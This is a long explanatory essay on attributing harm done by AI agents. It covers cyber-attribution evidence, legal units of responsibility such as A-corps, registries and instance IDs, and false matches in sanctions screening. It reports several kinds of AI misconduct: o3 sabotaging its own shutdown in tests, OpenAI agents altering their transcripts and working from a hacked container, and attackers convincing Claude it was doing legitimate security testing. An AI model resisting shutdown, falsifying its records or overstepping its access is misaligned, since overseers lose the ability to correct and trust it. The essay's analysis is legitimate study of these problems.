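This puts the chance that North Korea did it at about 99%. But an impostor with a collection of Lazarus malware could copy all three features from it. If an impostor who copied one would always copy the others too, the second and third clues add nothing:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 10 = \frac{10}{9}$$

The chance is now only about 53%. Even that may be too high, because the analyst should also lower her figure of ten to account for how easily someone could copy the features.

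Agreement between investigators can be misleading for the same reason. Britain publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, according to a government statement cited in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. But British intelligence had helped the American investigation, so the two governments may have relied on much of the same evidence.

The mistake is just as easy to make with an AI agent's accounts. If an agent uses an API key that belongs to a design firm, the provider's records will show the firm's name, bank card and office address. These details all come from one customer record, so they count as a single clue, and if the key was stolen, all three wrongly point to the firm.

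### Anthropic's November 2025 attribution

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent. On 13 November, Anthropic published a report on the campaign, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The attackers had convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. They aimed it at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

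Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It said with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Anthropic could see much more of the campaign than any victim could. A targeted bank might have seen someone scan its network and log in with a stolen password, using mostly free tools that many hackers share. Anthropic could see the instructions behind those actions, when people stepped in, and the operators' other targets. It also had the kinds of account records that it later used to link fake accounts to Chinese AI companies.

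The published report describes each phase of the campaign and how the attackers divided the work between people and AI. But it doesn't set out the evidence for blaming China, and it includes no network addresses, file fingerprints or account details that other companies could search for in their own logs. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the complete lack of these indicators. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the next day. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in total, often several per second, and outsiders could not have measured the speed themselves.

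Rid and Buchanan's levels help to separate what Anthropic showed from what it only asserted. Its logs should be very good evidence of what Claude did, and good evidence that the attacks belonged to one campaign. Prompts and account records may also contain strong evidence of a link to the Chinese state, but the attackers could have used false names and rented servers, and written instructions to look Chinese. Without seeing the evidence, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic ruled this out. It would have helped if Anthropic had given separate confidence levels for the campaign and the link to China.

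Anthropic can partly answer its critics. It notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company could compare its findings with their own. Withholding evidence is also common. Kaspersky, for example, gave the full details of its server trail to the police and paying customers but not to the public. A claim that nobody can check may still be right. Kaspersky dismissed the Washington Post's anonymous sources as unverifiable, but they had named the same agency that prosecutors later charged.

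Researchers discovered the forgery in Olympic Destroyer because many companies could examine the same file. If only one company had had the wiper and had published only its conclusion, a mistaken match with Lazarus could have gone uncorrected for years. AI providers are often in that position because nobody else has their logs.

### What carries over to AI agents

Of the evidence used to attribute cyberattacks, infrastructure and credentials apply best to AI agents. An agent needs a computer to run on, a model to call and access to the systems it attacks, and each of these usually leaves a record with some company. Attackers can steal or rent them anonymously, as the Olympic attackers did, but the records still give investigators a starting point. In the Hugging Face break-in, the name of one of OpenAI's servers was among the best clues.

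Habits are less useful for attributing an AI agent's actions than a human hacker's. Human hackers tend to stick with the way of working they learned, which is why the 2018 guide values tradecraft so highly. An agent's habits come largely from its model, which many other customers' agents also use. If two agents search a network in the same order and write similar code, that may show only that both run on Claude, just as the code shared with APT3's tool showed only that both programs drew on Mimikatz. The principal can also change an agent's habits by rewriting its instructions or switching to another model.

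Kaspersky found that the Olympic attackers worked mostly outside Korean office hours, which might have reflected their own time zone. Working hours are also less useful as evidence when the attacker is an agent, because it can work all night. But if a person has to approve its important steps, as in the campaign Anthropic described, the times of those approvals may still help show where that person lives.

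Intent can be the most misleading evidence. Investigators of the Olympic attack could ask which government wanted to spoil the Games. Asking who wanted the Hugging Face break-in would not have led to OpenAI, which did not want it. An agent's goal may be a side effect of its task that its principal never considered.

False evidence may also become easier to produce. The Olympic Destroyer attackers apparently forged one header by hand and left it inconsistent with the rest of the program. An agent could compare a fake with hundreds of genuine samples and fix such inconsistencies before anyone saw them. Some of OpenAI's agents had already learned to alter their own transcripts. Investigators should therefore give more weight to records the agent could not have written to, such as a bank's payment log or a provider's billing system.

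### How much confidence to require before acting

The evidence needed depends on the action. The bank needs only a reasonable suspicion to warn Mara that someone may be misusing her account. A provider should have at least moderate confidence that the harmful requests used an API key before suspending it, but doesn't need to know who sent them. The bank needs evidence of where money came from before freezing it. Only a prosecutor has to prove every link from the harmful act to a person, including what that person knew or intended.

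A paper summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* proposes that the standard of proof for attributing an attack to a government should rise with the severity of the response. A state would need to show that its attribution is more likely right than wrong before taking countermeasures, and have clear and convincing evidence before acting in self-defence. The paper is about states, but the principle fits AI agents well.

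The law often allows a freeze on weaker evidence than that. In Britain, where Mara banks, a court can freeze an account under the Proceeds of Crime Act if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or is meant for use in it. That standard is lower than the 2018 guide's standard for moderate confidence. A low standard is easier to defend when the freeze is short and covers only the suspicious money. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

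A simple calculation shows why the size of the freeze matters. Let B be the loss that a correct freeze prevents and C the harm that a mistaken freeze causes. If the two kinds of loss count equally, freezing does more good than harm on average when the chance of being right is greater than

$$\frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose freezing Mara's whole account would save her customers £4,000 if the suspicion is right, and cost her £1,000 in missed rent and late fees if it is wrong. The bank would need to be more than 20% sure to justify the freeze. If the bank holds only the disputed £4,000 and a mistake would cost her £100, the threshold falls to about 2.4%.

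Many people would say harming an innocent customer is worse than failing to prevent an equal loss. If the bank counts harm to Mara double, the threshold for freezing the whole account rises to about 33%, but the threshold for holding only the disputed money stays below 5%. The calculation also leaves out the harm that a correct freeze does to Mara if she isn't the thief.

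## Model, deployment, instance or principal: which one to hold responsible

The harm from a mistaken block also depends on what gets blocked. An authority could stop the threats to the broadband customers by blocking the model, Mara's retention agent, the three instances that wrote the threats, or Mara herself. In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein ask how the law should divide AI activity into units. They argue that nobody can decide who should pay for a harm until they know which AI caused it.

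### A trespass with no clear trespasser

The paper's main example takes place in 2030. A Claude app offers to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the householder taps "Yes". Claude makes 17 copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service running on GPT-7. A group of small Qwen models probes the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the home's devices, coordinates with them.

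Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door. One or more of the AIs entered default passwords that nobody had changed, and the home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, which the FBI considers a crime.

The householder can't find out which AI did it. The Qwen models had consulted MeshBoost, a network-mapping service, which says it only passes on what its users provide. Claude, GPT-7 and Alexa all report that they stayed within the householder's settings. The Qwen instances no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the build of Claude that authorised the connection. It is also unclear whether to treat the 18 Claude instances as one suspect or 18.

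### Thin and thick identity

The paper separates two problems, one of which is thin identity. This means tying each act to a human principal, much as banks tie each account to a customer. No one needs to count a householder's Claude instances, as long as each one can be traced to that householder.

Thin identity is hard to achieve because people have reasons to hide their connection to an agent. In one hypothetical case, a stranger tells GPT-7 to build a network of hijacked devices, and GPT-7 starts 15 Qwen instances, which trick a householder's Claude into helping. Investigators who traced the attack only as far as Claude would blame a victim. Even careful users may prefer untraceable agents because they could be liable for whatever the agents do.

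Thick identity means identifying lasting AI units with coherent goals, so that the law can act on the AIs themselves. The paper compares an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Walmart may share the blame, but the law also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. AI agents also make many decisions that no person reviews. Whether or not it is conscious, a capable agent has a reason to avoid a harmful act if committing it would mean losing the money or computing power it needs for its goal.

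A penalty works only if it reaches the right unit. The paper describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI could resemble the twins in either case.

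There is little evidence about which pair they resemble. The paper cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when told that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The paper presents this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the warning may only have made the shutdown sound more serious.

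It is also unclear how well legal penalties would work on AIs. The paper refers sceptics to an online simulation of models responding to legal incentives, but an agent that reads about a penalty in a simulation may behave differently from one in the middle of a long task. Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

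I think thin identity matters much more for finding accounts. A bank that wants to return £4,000 to Mara's customers needs to know whose agent took it, not whether a dozen instances shared a goal.

### The algorithmic corporation

The paper's solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are.

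When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives a secret cryptographic key that controls the company's assets. The manager can issue limited tokens to other AIs. In the trespass example, one copy of Claude might get a token to inspect the network settings but not change them, and another might get one to spend up to $100. Banks and shops would check each token against a public registry. The law would treat whatever an AI did with a valid token as the company's own act, even if the AI had exceeded its orders.

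This lets investigators establish thin identity, because they can trace a token to the company and then to its owners. According to the paper, thick identity should develop by itself. The AIs that run an A-corp need its money and computing power, so they have a reason to share control only with AIs whose goals match theirs. A-corps whose AIs choose badly will waste their assets and fail. The A-corps that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, and nobody has to count the AI copies inside them.

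Suppose Mara's employer had put her retention agent in an A-corp with £50,000. The 20 customers who paid the fake fee could sue the A-corp and recover their £4,000. If it had only £1,000, they would get £50 each, unless a court made the owner pay the rest.

The A-corp has serious gaps as a way to trace harm, though. A token leaves a record only where somebody asks for it, and the defence contractor's network required just a password. The A-corp's records might show which AI paid for MeshBoost's service, but not which one logged in to the contractor's network. The paper proposes that the law require businesses to check tokens, but this wouldn't help with a system that an agent has broken into.

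An agent can also steal the resources it needs. According to the paper, an AI without an A-corp would have trouble buying computing power. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents worked from a hacked container and stored files in a stranger's account, so they didn't have to buy computing power or storage.

The paper's rule also seems to make the A-corp liable when a thief's agent uses a stolen token. American law limits what a bank customer loses to a thief if she reports the theft promptly, but an A-corp could lose everything the token allowed the thief to spend. This gives its managers a good reason to limit what each token permits, but it is harsh on an owner who did nothing wrong.

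### What blocking each unit does

| Unit | Evidence that identifies it | What an authority could stop | Who a block can hit by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's logs, or the style of the output | Every use of the model that the provider hosts | All of the model's other users |
| Deployment | Its instructions, tools and service account | One operator's agents of that kind | That operator's customers |
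| Instance | Its transcript, start time and session number | One running copy | The person whose task it was doing |
| Principal | Contracts, payments, and records of who gave the instructions | The person's accounts and everything they pay for | Family, staff, or the victim of a stolen login |

Blocking a model can affect a huge number of people and still fail to stop an attack. In the July break-in, blocking GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off its customers but left most of the attacking agents running, because those agents used OpenAI's unreleased model. The right response was to stop the deployment they were part of, OpenAI's ExploitGym test.

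In a hypothetical case, a provider hosts one model, which customers use in 50 deployments of 40 instances each, or 2,000 instances in total. A marketing agency runs ten of these deployments for different clients, all with the same API key. It earns a commission on every payment and has told some of its agents to threaten people who owe money. Thirty instances are sending threats, 24 in a deployment for a broadband company and 6 in one for a gym. When the provider searches its logs, it flags 27 of the 30, along with two harmless instances.

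| What the authority blocks | Harmful instances stopped | Harmless instances stopped | Harmful instances missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The model | 30 | 1,970 | 0 |
| The agency, as principal | 30 | 370 | 0 |
| The shared API key | 30 | 370 | 0 |
| Both deployments | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| The broadband deployment only | 24 | 16 | 6 |
| The flagged instances | 27 | 2 | 3 |

Blocking the flagged instances, which has a precision of 93%, looks best only at first. If each of the three missed instances copies itself every hour, and every copy does the same, there will be 48 harmful instances after four hours, more than at the start.

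Blocking the key and blocking the agency stop the same instances but have different consequences. If the provider cancels only the key, the agency may be able to get another and start again. If a court freezes everything the agency owns, restarting is much harder, but the agency's staff, none of whom appear in the table, may not get paid.

I would pause both deployments. Pausing them for an hour would lose 50 hours of work by harmless instances, compared with 1,970 hours if the provider paused the whole model. The provider's staff can then check 80 transcripts instead of 2,000 and restart the harmless instances. If they don't yet know that the gym's deployment is involved, they could briefly suspend the key instead.

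### Numbering instances and registering owners

Authorities can't reliably stop a single instance unless they can recognise it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving each instance, by which they mean roughly one chat session, its own identifier. The identifier would combine a code for the AI system with a code for the session, and could link to other information, such as past incidents.

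Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming several discussion forums. If one forum cancels the agent's API token, the agent can keep spamming the others. But if every forum reports the same identifier to the company running the agent, the company can find the instance and shut it down. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such an identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets the system restrict one program without affecting the others.

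An instance identifier doesn't show who should pay for the harm, so other proposals also register the owner. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop in August, in which an agent gets a pseudonymous identifier by registering with a third party and naming its principal. Like a car's licence plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but the registry can trace it to a person or company.

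*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration for agents. The first gives an agent an identifier, and the second adds legal protections to encourage people to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that the second tier also records the agent's function, its permissions and who is responsible for deploying it. The third, full registration, requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes harm. Werbach hopes the records will make agents insurable, so that the system can sustain itself without government mandates.

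Registration can also go out of date while an agent is running. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that someone could register an agent, build a good reputation, and then secretly swap its model for a malicious one. They propose checking whether the agent still behaves like the registered model. Until a check like this works reliably, a registry entry is better evidence of who owns an agent than of which model it runs.

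### Holding only people responsible

Many scholars would not assign responsibility to AIs themselves. *How to Count AIs* quotes the law professor Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that making AIs legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have been legal persons, but each has acted through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced.

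I find this persuasive as a starting point, but it doesn't settle which people should be liable. A developer can fix a model for every customer but usually doesn't know what Mara told her agent to do, while Mara knows but can't retrain the model. It makes sense to hold each responsible for what they could have prevented. The argument for the A-corp is strongest when neither could reasonably have prevented the harm, because its assets could still compensate the victims.

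In May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to allow similar companies, run entirely by AI. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib discuss the bill in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), a summary of their proposal. They approve of making such companies pay for the harm their agents do, but criticise the bill for including no registry, keys or disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim would have a right to compensation but would not know which company to sue.

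Argentine senator Daniel Bensusán worried that nobody would answer for the harm, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026). In August, the government's leader in the Senate, Patricia Bullrich, announced that automated companies without human participation would need a responsible person after all. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that this could be a human or a legal entity, though the wording was still under discussion. If another company can fill the role, investigators may still have to look for a human behind it.

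Delaware is planning a more cautious trial. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a company that an AI manages and a single person or organisation owns. The company must log its activities and hold enough capital, and it can't do banking. Officials can suspend it or ask a court to dissolve it, and the programme ends after 30 months. Both writers are promoting the plan. Nay's company is leading the public-private partnership behind it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

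### Copies, shell companies and privacy

Copying and merging complicate any system that numbers instances. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each copy a new identifier linked to the original. When several instances combine, the result would get an identifier linked to all of them. If the agency's 30 harmful instances were copied from one original, investigators could use these links to find all 30. But a user can break the link by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

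The A-corp avoids this problem by treating every copy that uses its tokens as part of the company. But owners can use companies to escape liability. A fraudster could put £100 into an A-corp, let its agents steal £4,000, move the money out and abandon the company. Hadfield and colleagues list this kind of evasion among the risks of making agents legal persons.

*How to Count AIs* replies that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. If this proved inadequate, the law could make owners liable for all of an A-corp's debts. Delaware's plan likewise removes the owner's protection if the owner commits fraud through the company or fails to fund it properly. These rules help only if the registered owner is the real one. If the fraudster pays a student to sign the forms, the victims will trace the company to the student, who has no money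 to compensate them.

Registries also create privacy risks for people who have done nothing wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Criminals could use leaked records of agents' activity to choose targets.

Hadfield and colleagues would have a neutral third party hold the sensitive data and disclose it only through a legal process. *How to Count AIs* describes a similar arrangement by analogy with credit cards, where the shop can see that the card is valid but only the bank knows who the customer is. This privacy fits poorly with the paper's proposal to record changes of ownership publicly, as is done with real estate.

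Privacy can also make agents harder to trace. Hadfield and colleagues call their identifiers "pairwise", which in other identity systems means that each service sees a different pseudonym for the same user. If their design works this way, two forums couldn't tell from their identifiers that the same agent had spammed them both. They would have to ask the registry, and asking may take too long to stop an agent that is still making copies of itself.

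Identifiers can also point to the wrong person. Chan and colleagues warn that if an attacker's agent can pose as another user's agent, people who trust the identifier too much may accuse an innocent user who lacks the expertise to show what went wrong. They advise against using identifiers as the only evidence in an investigation.

### Whether one unit can do both jobs

I don't think one unit can serve both urgent containment and later liability. To contain the harm, an authority needs something it can block within minutes that covers any copies of the agent but spares most bystanders. This will usually be a deployment or a credential. Liability requires someone who could have prevented the harm or can pay for it, and a deployment has no money of its own. The person who pays may also not be the one who loses service. For example, if an outsider hijacks a company's agent, the provider may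 have to stop the company's deployment even though the outsider is to blame.

The A-corp comes closest to doing both, because the same company controls the agents' tokens and holds the assets that can compensate victims. But *How to Count AIs* predicts that the cost of registering and funding A-corps will discourage people from creating one for every instance. A typical A-corp would therefore contain many agents, and blocking all of its tokens could stop hundreds of harmless ones. A sensible authority would cancel only the tokens involved and sue the company later, so it would still use two different units.

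Identifying instances lets the provider restart the harmless agents soon after a pause, and it can later help show whose task each harmful agent was doing. The provider should therefore save the transcripts before it shuts anything down. In the trespass example, the Qwen instances had disappeared months before anyone asked what they had done.

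## False matches in sanctions and money-laundering screening

Identifiers pointed to the wrong people long before anyone proposed giving them to AI agents. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law to buy a car. After the couple agreed on a price, the dealer ran a credit check, and the salesman said Nissan wouldn't sell Ramirez the car because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife had to buy it in her own name.

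TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, had put an alert on Ramirez's credit report because his name matched names on the sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), though he was not on the list himself. The list includes terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the report also gave details of the two men he supposedly matched, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. The same report showed that Ramirez was born in 1976, but the salesman refused to check any further.

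TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002. Its supplier's software compared only first and last names. For bankruptcies and tax liens, TransUnion required at least one more identifier, such as a birth date.

An earlier customer, Sandra Cortez, had sued TransUnion in 2005 after a false alert delayed her car purchase for hours. She won, and in 2010 an appeals court said the company could have compared birth dates. TransUnion instead began calling its alerts "potential" matches and changed its software to accept only exact matches. This cut the false-positive rate, the share of innocent people who got an alert, from about 5% to about 0.5%. But TransUnion presented no data showing that any of the alerts it sold were correct, so the precision may have been zero both before and after the change.

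### Who could recover damages

Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people with false alerts. All of them had asked TransUnion for their own credit reports in the first seven months of 2011. TransUnion sent each of them a copy without the alert, then a separate letter about the possible match.

In 2017 a jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act in three ways. It hadn't used reasonable procedures to make the alerts accurate, it had left the alerts out of the reports it sent to the people concerned, and it had sent them letters without the required summary of their rights. The jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages, which don't require proof of a financial loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The awards totaled about $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

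In June 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* that most of the class could not recover damages, because people who sue in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 people to possible creditors during a seven-month period, which the Court considered similar to defamation. The other 6,332 people had false alerts only in TransUnion's own files. The Court compared that to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. According to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the risk that TransUnion might send out an alert later could justify a court order to stop it, but not damages. SCOTUSblog reports that only Ramirez could recover for the confusing mailings, because nobody else had shown that they opened theirs.

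Four of the nine justices dissented. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the people whose reports TransUnion had not shared were harmed too, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Limits Consumer Suits in Win for TransUnion*.

The case ended with a $9 million settlement, worth over $2,200 to each person who qualified. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re: Motion for Final Approval* (2022) records that 305 of the other 6,332 people claimed TransUnion had sent out their reports too, and that 147 of these claims were valid. TransUnion had therefore sent out reports on more than 1,853 people.

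Customers struggle to prove that a company shared an alert, because the company has the records. In the *Joint Report re: Post-Appeal Proceedings* (2021), lawyers for the class alleged that TransUnion had said this information wasn't reasonably accessible, though it kept a log of which client bought each alert and when. They also alleged that TransUnion kept matching by name alone for years after telling the court it had started filtering by birth date. One man's 2018 report allegedly linked him to someone whose birth date was 33 years from his own.

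The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), an opinion meant for the whole industry, stated that matching by name alone is not a reasonable procedure. The agency withdrew the opinion in May 2025, but the law it interpreted still requires reasonable procedures.

### How name matching works

A bank can't avoid false matches simply by accepting only identical names. In November 2025, Britain fined the Bank of Scotland £160,000 because its software had raised no alert for a sanctioned person whose Russian name had a different spelling in English, according to AML Analytics' *Fuzzy Matching in AML Screening* (2026). Most banks therefore use fuzzy matching, which also looks for names that are nearly the same. Two Federal Reserve researchers, Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*,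 describe the main methods. A typical search goes like this:

1. The software puts both names into a standard form. It removes capitals and punctuation and changes "Ltd" to "limited". This can introduce errors, since "St." can mean "street" or "saint".
2. It allows for different spellings. The same Russian first name can become Sergei, Sergey or Sergej in the Roman alphabet. Some software also compares how names sound.
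3. It gives each pair of names a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100.
4. It raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold, often between 80 and 95.
5. A person or another program compares birth dates, addresses and passport numbers to rule out false matches.

One common score uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of letters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other:

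$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{edits}}{\text{length of the longer name}}\right)$$

"Cortez" and "Cortes" differ by one letter out of six, so they score 83. Other methods give more weight to the start of a name, or sort the words alphabetically first so that "Kuznetsov Sergei" matches "Sergei Kuznetsov".

Suppose a sanctions list includes a fictional Sergei Kuznetsov, born in 1961, and a bank has these three customers:

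| Customer | Born | Edits | Score | Is he the man on the list? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sergey Kuznetsov | 1988 | 1 | 94 | No |
| Sergei Kuznets | 1974 | 2 | 88 | No |
| Sergej Kuznecov | 1961 | 3 | 81 | Yes |

The true match has the lowest score. With a threshold of 85, the bank would flag the two innocent customers and miss him. With a threshold of 80, it would flag all three, and checking their birth years would clear the other two.

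The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose the bank screens 200,000 customers against the whole list, and three of them are really on it:

| Rule | Listed people found | Innocent people flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Score of at least 90 | 2 of 3 | 40 | 4.8% |
| Score of at least 80 | 3 of 3 | 600 | 0.5% |
| Score of at least 80, and birth years no more than one year apart | 3 of 3 | 30 | 9.1% |

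Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 catches one more sanctioned person and flags 560 more innocent ones. The birth-year check removes 95% of the false matches if birth years are spread evenly over about 60 years. With the check, the bank can use the lower threshold and still flag fewer innocent people than it did at 90 without the check.

A birth date helps only if both records have it right. OFAC's entry for one of the men who "matched" Ramirez gave his birth year as 196*, with the last digit missing. That could rule out someone born in 1976, but not an innocent man born in 1964.

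Regulators mainly test for missed matches. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA (2026), tested companies' screening systems with names from UN, EU and Finnish lists, without using real customers or payments. A test like this can reveal which listed people a system would miss. A regulator also needs a realistic set of ordinary customers to find out how many innocent people the system would flag.

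### What "90% to 95% of alerts are false" means

Banks also use software to look for signs of money laundering, such as a series of payments just below the amount the bank must report. People who sell or advise on this software often claim that 90% to 95% of its alerts are false. Furst attributes the figure to the consulting firm PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on a software company's website. But Furst doesn't say how many banks or alerts PwC looked at, or how anyone decided which alerts were false.

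PwC's *Towards Better Transaction Monitoring* (2019) describes how banks normally decide which alerts are false positives. An analyst reviews each alert, and the bank reports the activity to the authorities if it seems suspicious. If the bank chooses not to report it, the bank treats the alert as a false positive and does no further work on it.

Analysts' decisions to dismiss or report alerts don't reliably show who was laundering money. PwC describes analysts who must get through large numbers of alerts and often record little or no reason for their decisions, so some alerts they dismiss may involve real crimes. A report is also only a suspicion, and the customer may be innocent.

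The term "false-positive rate" also causes confusion. Furst gives the example of a rule that flags ten transactions between $9,500 and $9,999, only one of which is suspicious, and calls this a 90% false-positive rate. But 90% is the share of alerts that are false, which means the rule's precision is 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent transactions that the rule flags. If the bank had 100,000 innocent transactions that day and flagged nine, the rate was 0.009%. TransUnion's alerts had a false-positive rate of only about 0.5%, yet every alert may have been wrong.

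Other estimates are similar but no easier to check. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* cites a 2025 study by the research firm Everest Group, in which 2% to 4% of alerts were serious enough to report. It also cites the consulting firm McKinsey for the claim that banks usually act on only one or two alerts in every hundred. Sanction Scanner sells software that promises fewer false alerts, so it has a reason to choose striking figures. They support the general point that most alerts lead nowhere, but they can't show how often banks harm innocent customers, because an alert is only the first of several possible steps:

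| Step | What it means | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Software has found something that fits a rule | Often none, though a sanctions alert can delay a payment |
| Report | The bank has told the authorities that it is suspicious | No direct effect, and the bank normally keeps it secret |
| Account closure | The bank no longer wants the customer | Has to find another bank |
| Freeze | The bank or an authority stops money leaving | Can't use the money |

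Even if 95% of a bank's alerts are false, it may freeze very few innocent people's accounts if it checks every alert carefully first. If it freezes accounts as soon as the software raises an alert, most of those accounts will probably belong to innocent people. The number of suspicious activity reports doesn't show how many accounts banks closed or froze.

A bank can also reduce its false alerts by screening less thoroughly. Jersey's financial regulator advises firms to keep the number of alerts manageable, according to Comsure. This is sensible if they do it by improving their matching. But PwC describes a bank with $340 billion in assets that US regulators criticised in 2018 for effectively capping its alerts, allegedly at the number its staff could handle. The cap would have spared some innocent customers an investigation, but it could also have let real money laundering go undetected.

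None of these figures includes a true-positive rate. To calculate one, a bank would need to know about the money launderers it never noticed.

### Language models compared with fuzzy matching

Researchers can measure missed matches as well as false ones if they build a test with known answers. Allen and Hatfield did this with 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists. They paired each with four others: an exact copy, another way of writing it, a similar-looking name or address that was different, and an obviously different one. For example, "Mellat Insurance Company" should match "Mellat Ins. Co." but not "Mellot Insurance Corp."

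This produced 2,756 pairs. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help write the difficult ones, which they then reviewed. They asked eight other language models, a larger and a smaller one from each of four companies, to score how likely each pair was to match, and compared the scores with those from standard fuzzy-matching methods.

The larger models made 92% fewer false matches than the best fuzzy method and found 11% more of the real ones. The smaller models made 80% fewer false matches and found about as many real ones as the larger models. The 11% is a relative improvement, so if the fuzzy method found 80 out of 100 real matches, the larger models would find about 89.

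Fuzzy methods gave similar average scores to the difficult matches and the difficult non-matches, the same weakness as in the Kuznetsov example. The language models scored most of them above 90 or below 10, so the choice of threshold hardly mattered.

On the raw text, the language models found 40% more real matches than the average fuzzy method. That gap fell to about 17% once the researchers had standardised common abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "Rd", but the reduction in false matches stayed about the same.

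Language models were much slower, though. The larger ones took about three minutes to compare 400 pairs, while the fuzzy methods took about seven thousandths of a second. One of the larger models would take about 75 minutes to compare one customer with a list of 10,000 names, one at a time.

The researchers therefore used fuzzy matching first and sent only the uncertain pairs to a language model. Scores below 45 counted as non-matches, and scores above 98 as matches. This cut the time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest models halved the remaining time. However, they chose the cut-offs from results on their own data, so the method may work less well on other names.

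Among other differences from real screening, half of the pairs in the test were true matches, whereas hardly any of a bank's customers are on a sanctions list. Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom are sanctioned, and its fuzzy software finds eight of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. If the improvements in the study carried over exactly, a language model would find about nine and wrongly flag 800. About 9,200 fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but about 99% of those flagged would still be innocent.

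The study left out individuals' names, partly because many are transliterations. All ten countries it covered mainly use the Roman alphabet, while many names on OFAC's lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. A language model also generated the difficult pairs, so they may have been easier for other language models than the mistakes people make in real records.

Ramirez's first and last names were on the list, so even a perfect language model comparing only those names would have reported a match. Clearing him required his birth date.

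Companies have since begun to use language models for similar work. OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a system for finding duplicate entries across lists of sanctioned people and politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held important public positions). After ordinary software finds a possible match, one language model decides whether the entries refer to the same person, and another looks for reasons to doubt that decision. If the models disagree, a person reviews the match. This should catch some mistakes, but if both models make the same mistake, nobody will review the match.

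### Matching devices, cards and behaviour

An AI agent has no birth date, so a bank has to look for its accounts by matching other things, such as devices, network addresses, payment cards or behavior. This works much like matching names. A browser update can slightly change a device's fingerprint, as a new transliteration changes a name, so the bank has to decide how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. A stricter threshold flags fewer innocent customers but is more likely to miss the agent after an update.

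An exact match can mean very little, because different people can share the same name or browser fingerprint. Ramirez had the same first and last name as two sanctioned men, and the tests of web agents suggest that everyone who uses ChatGPT agent may have much the same browser fingerprint.

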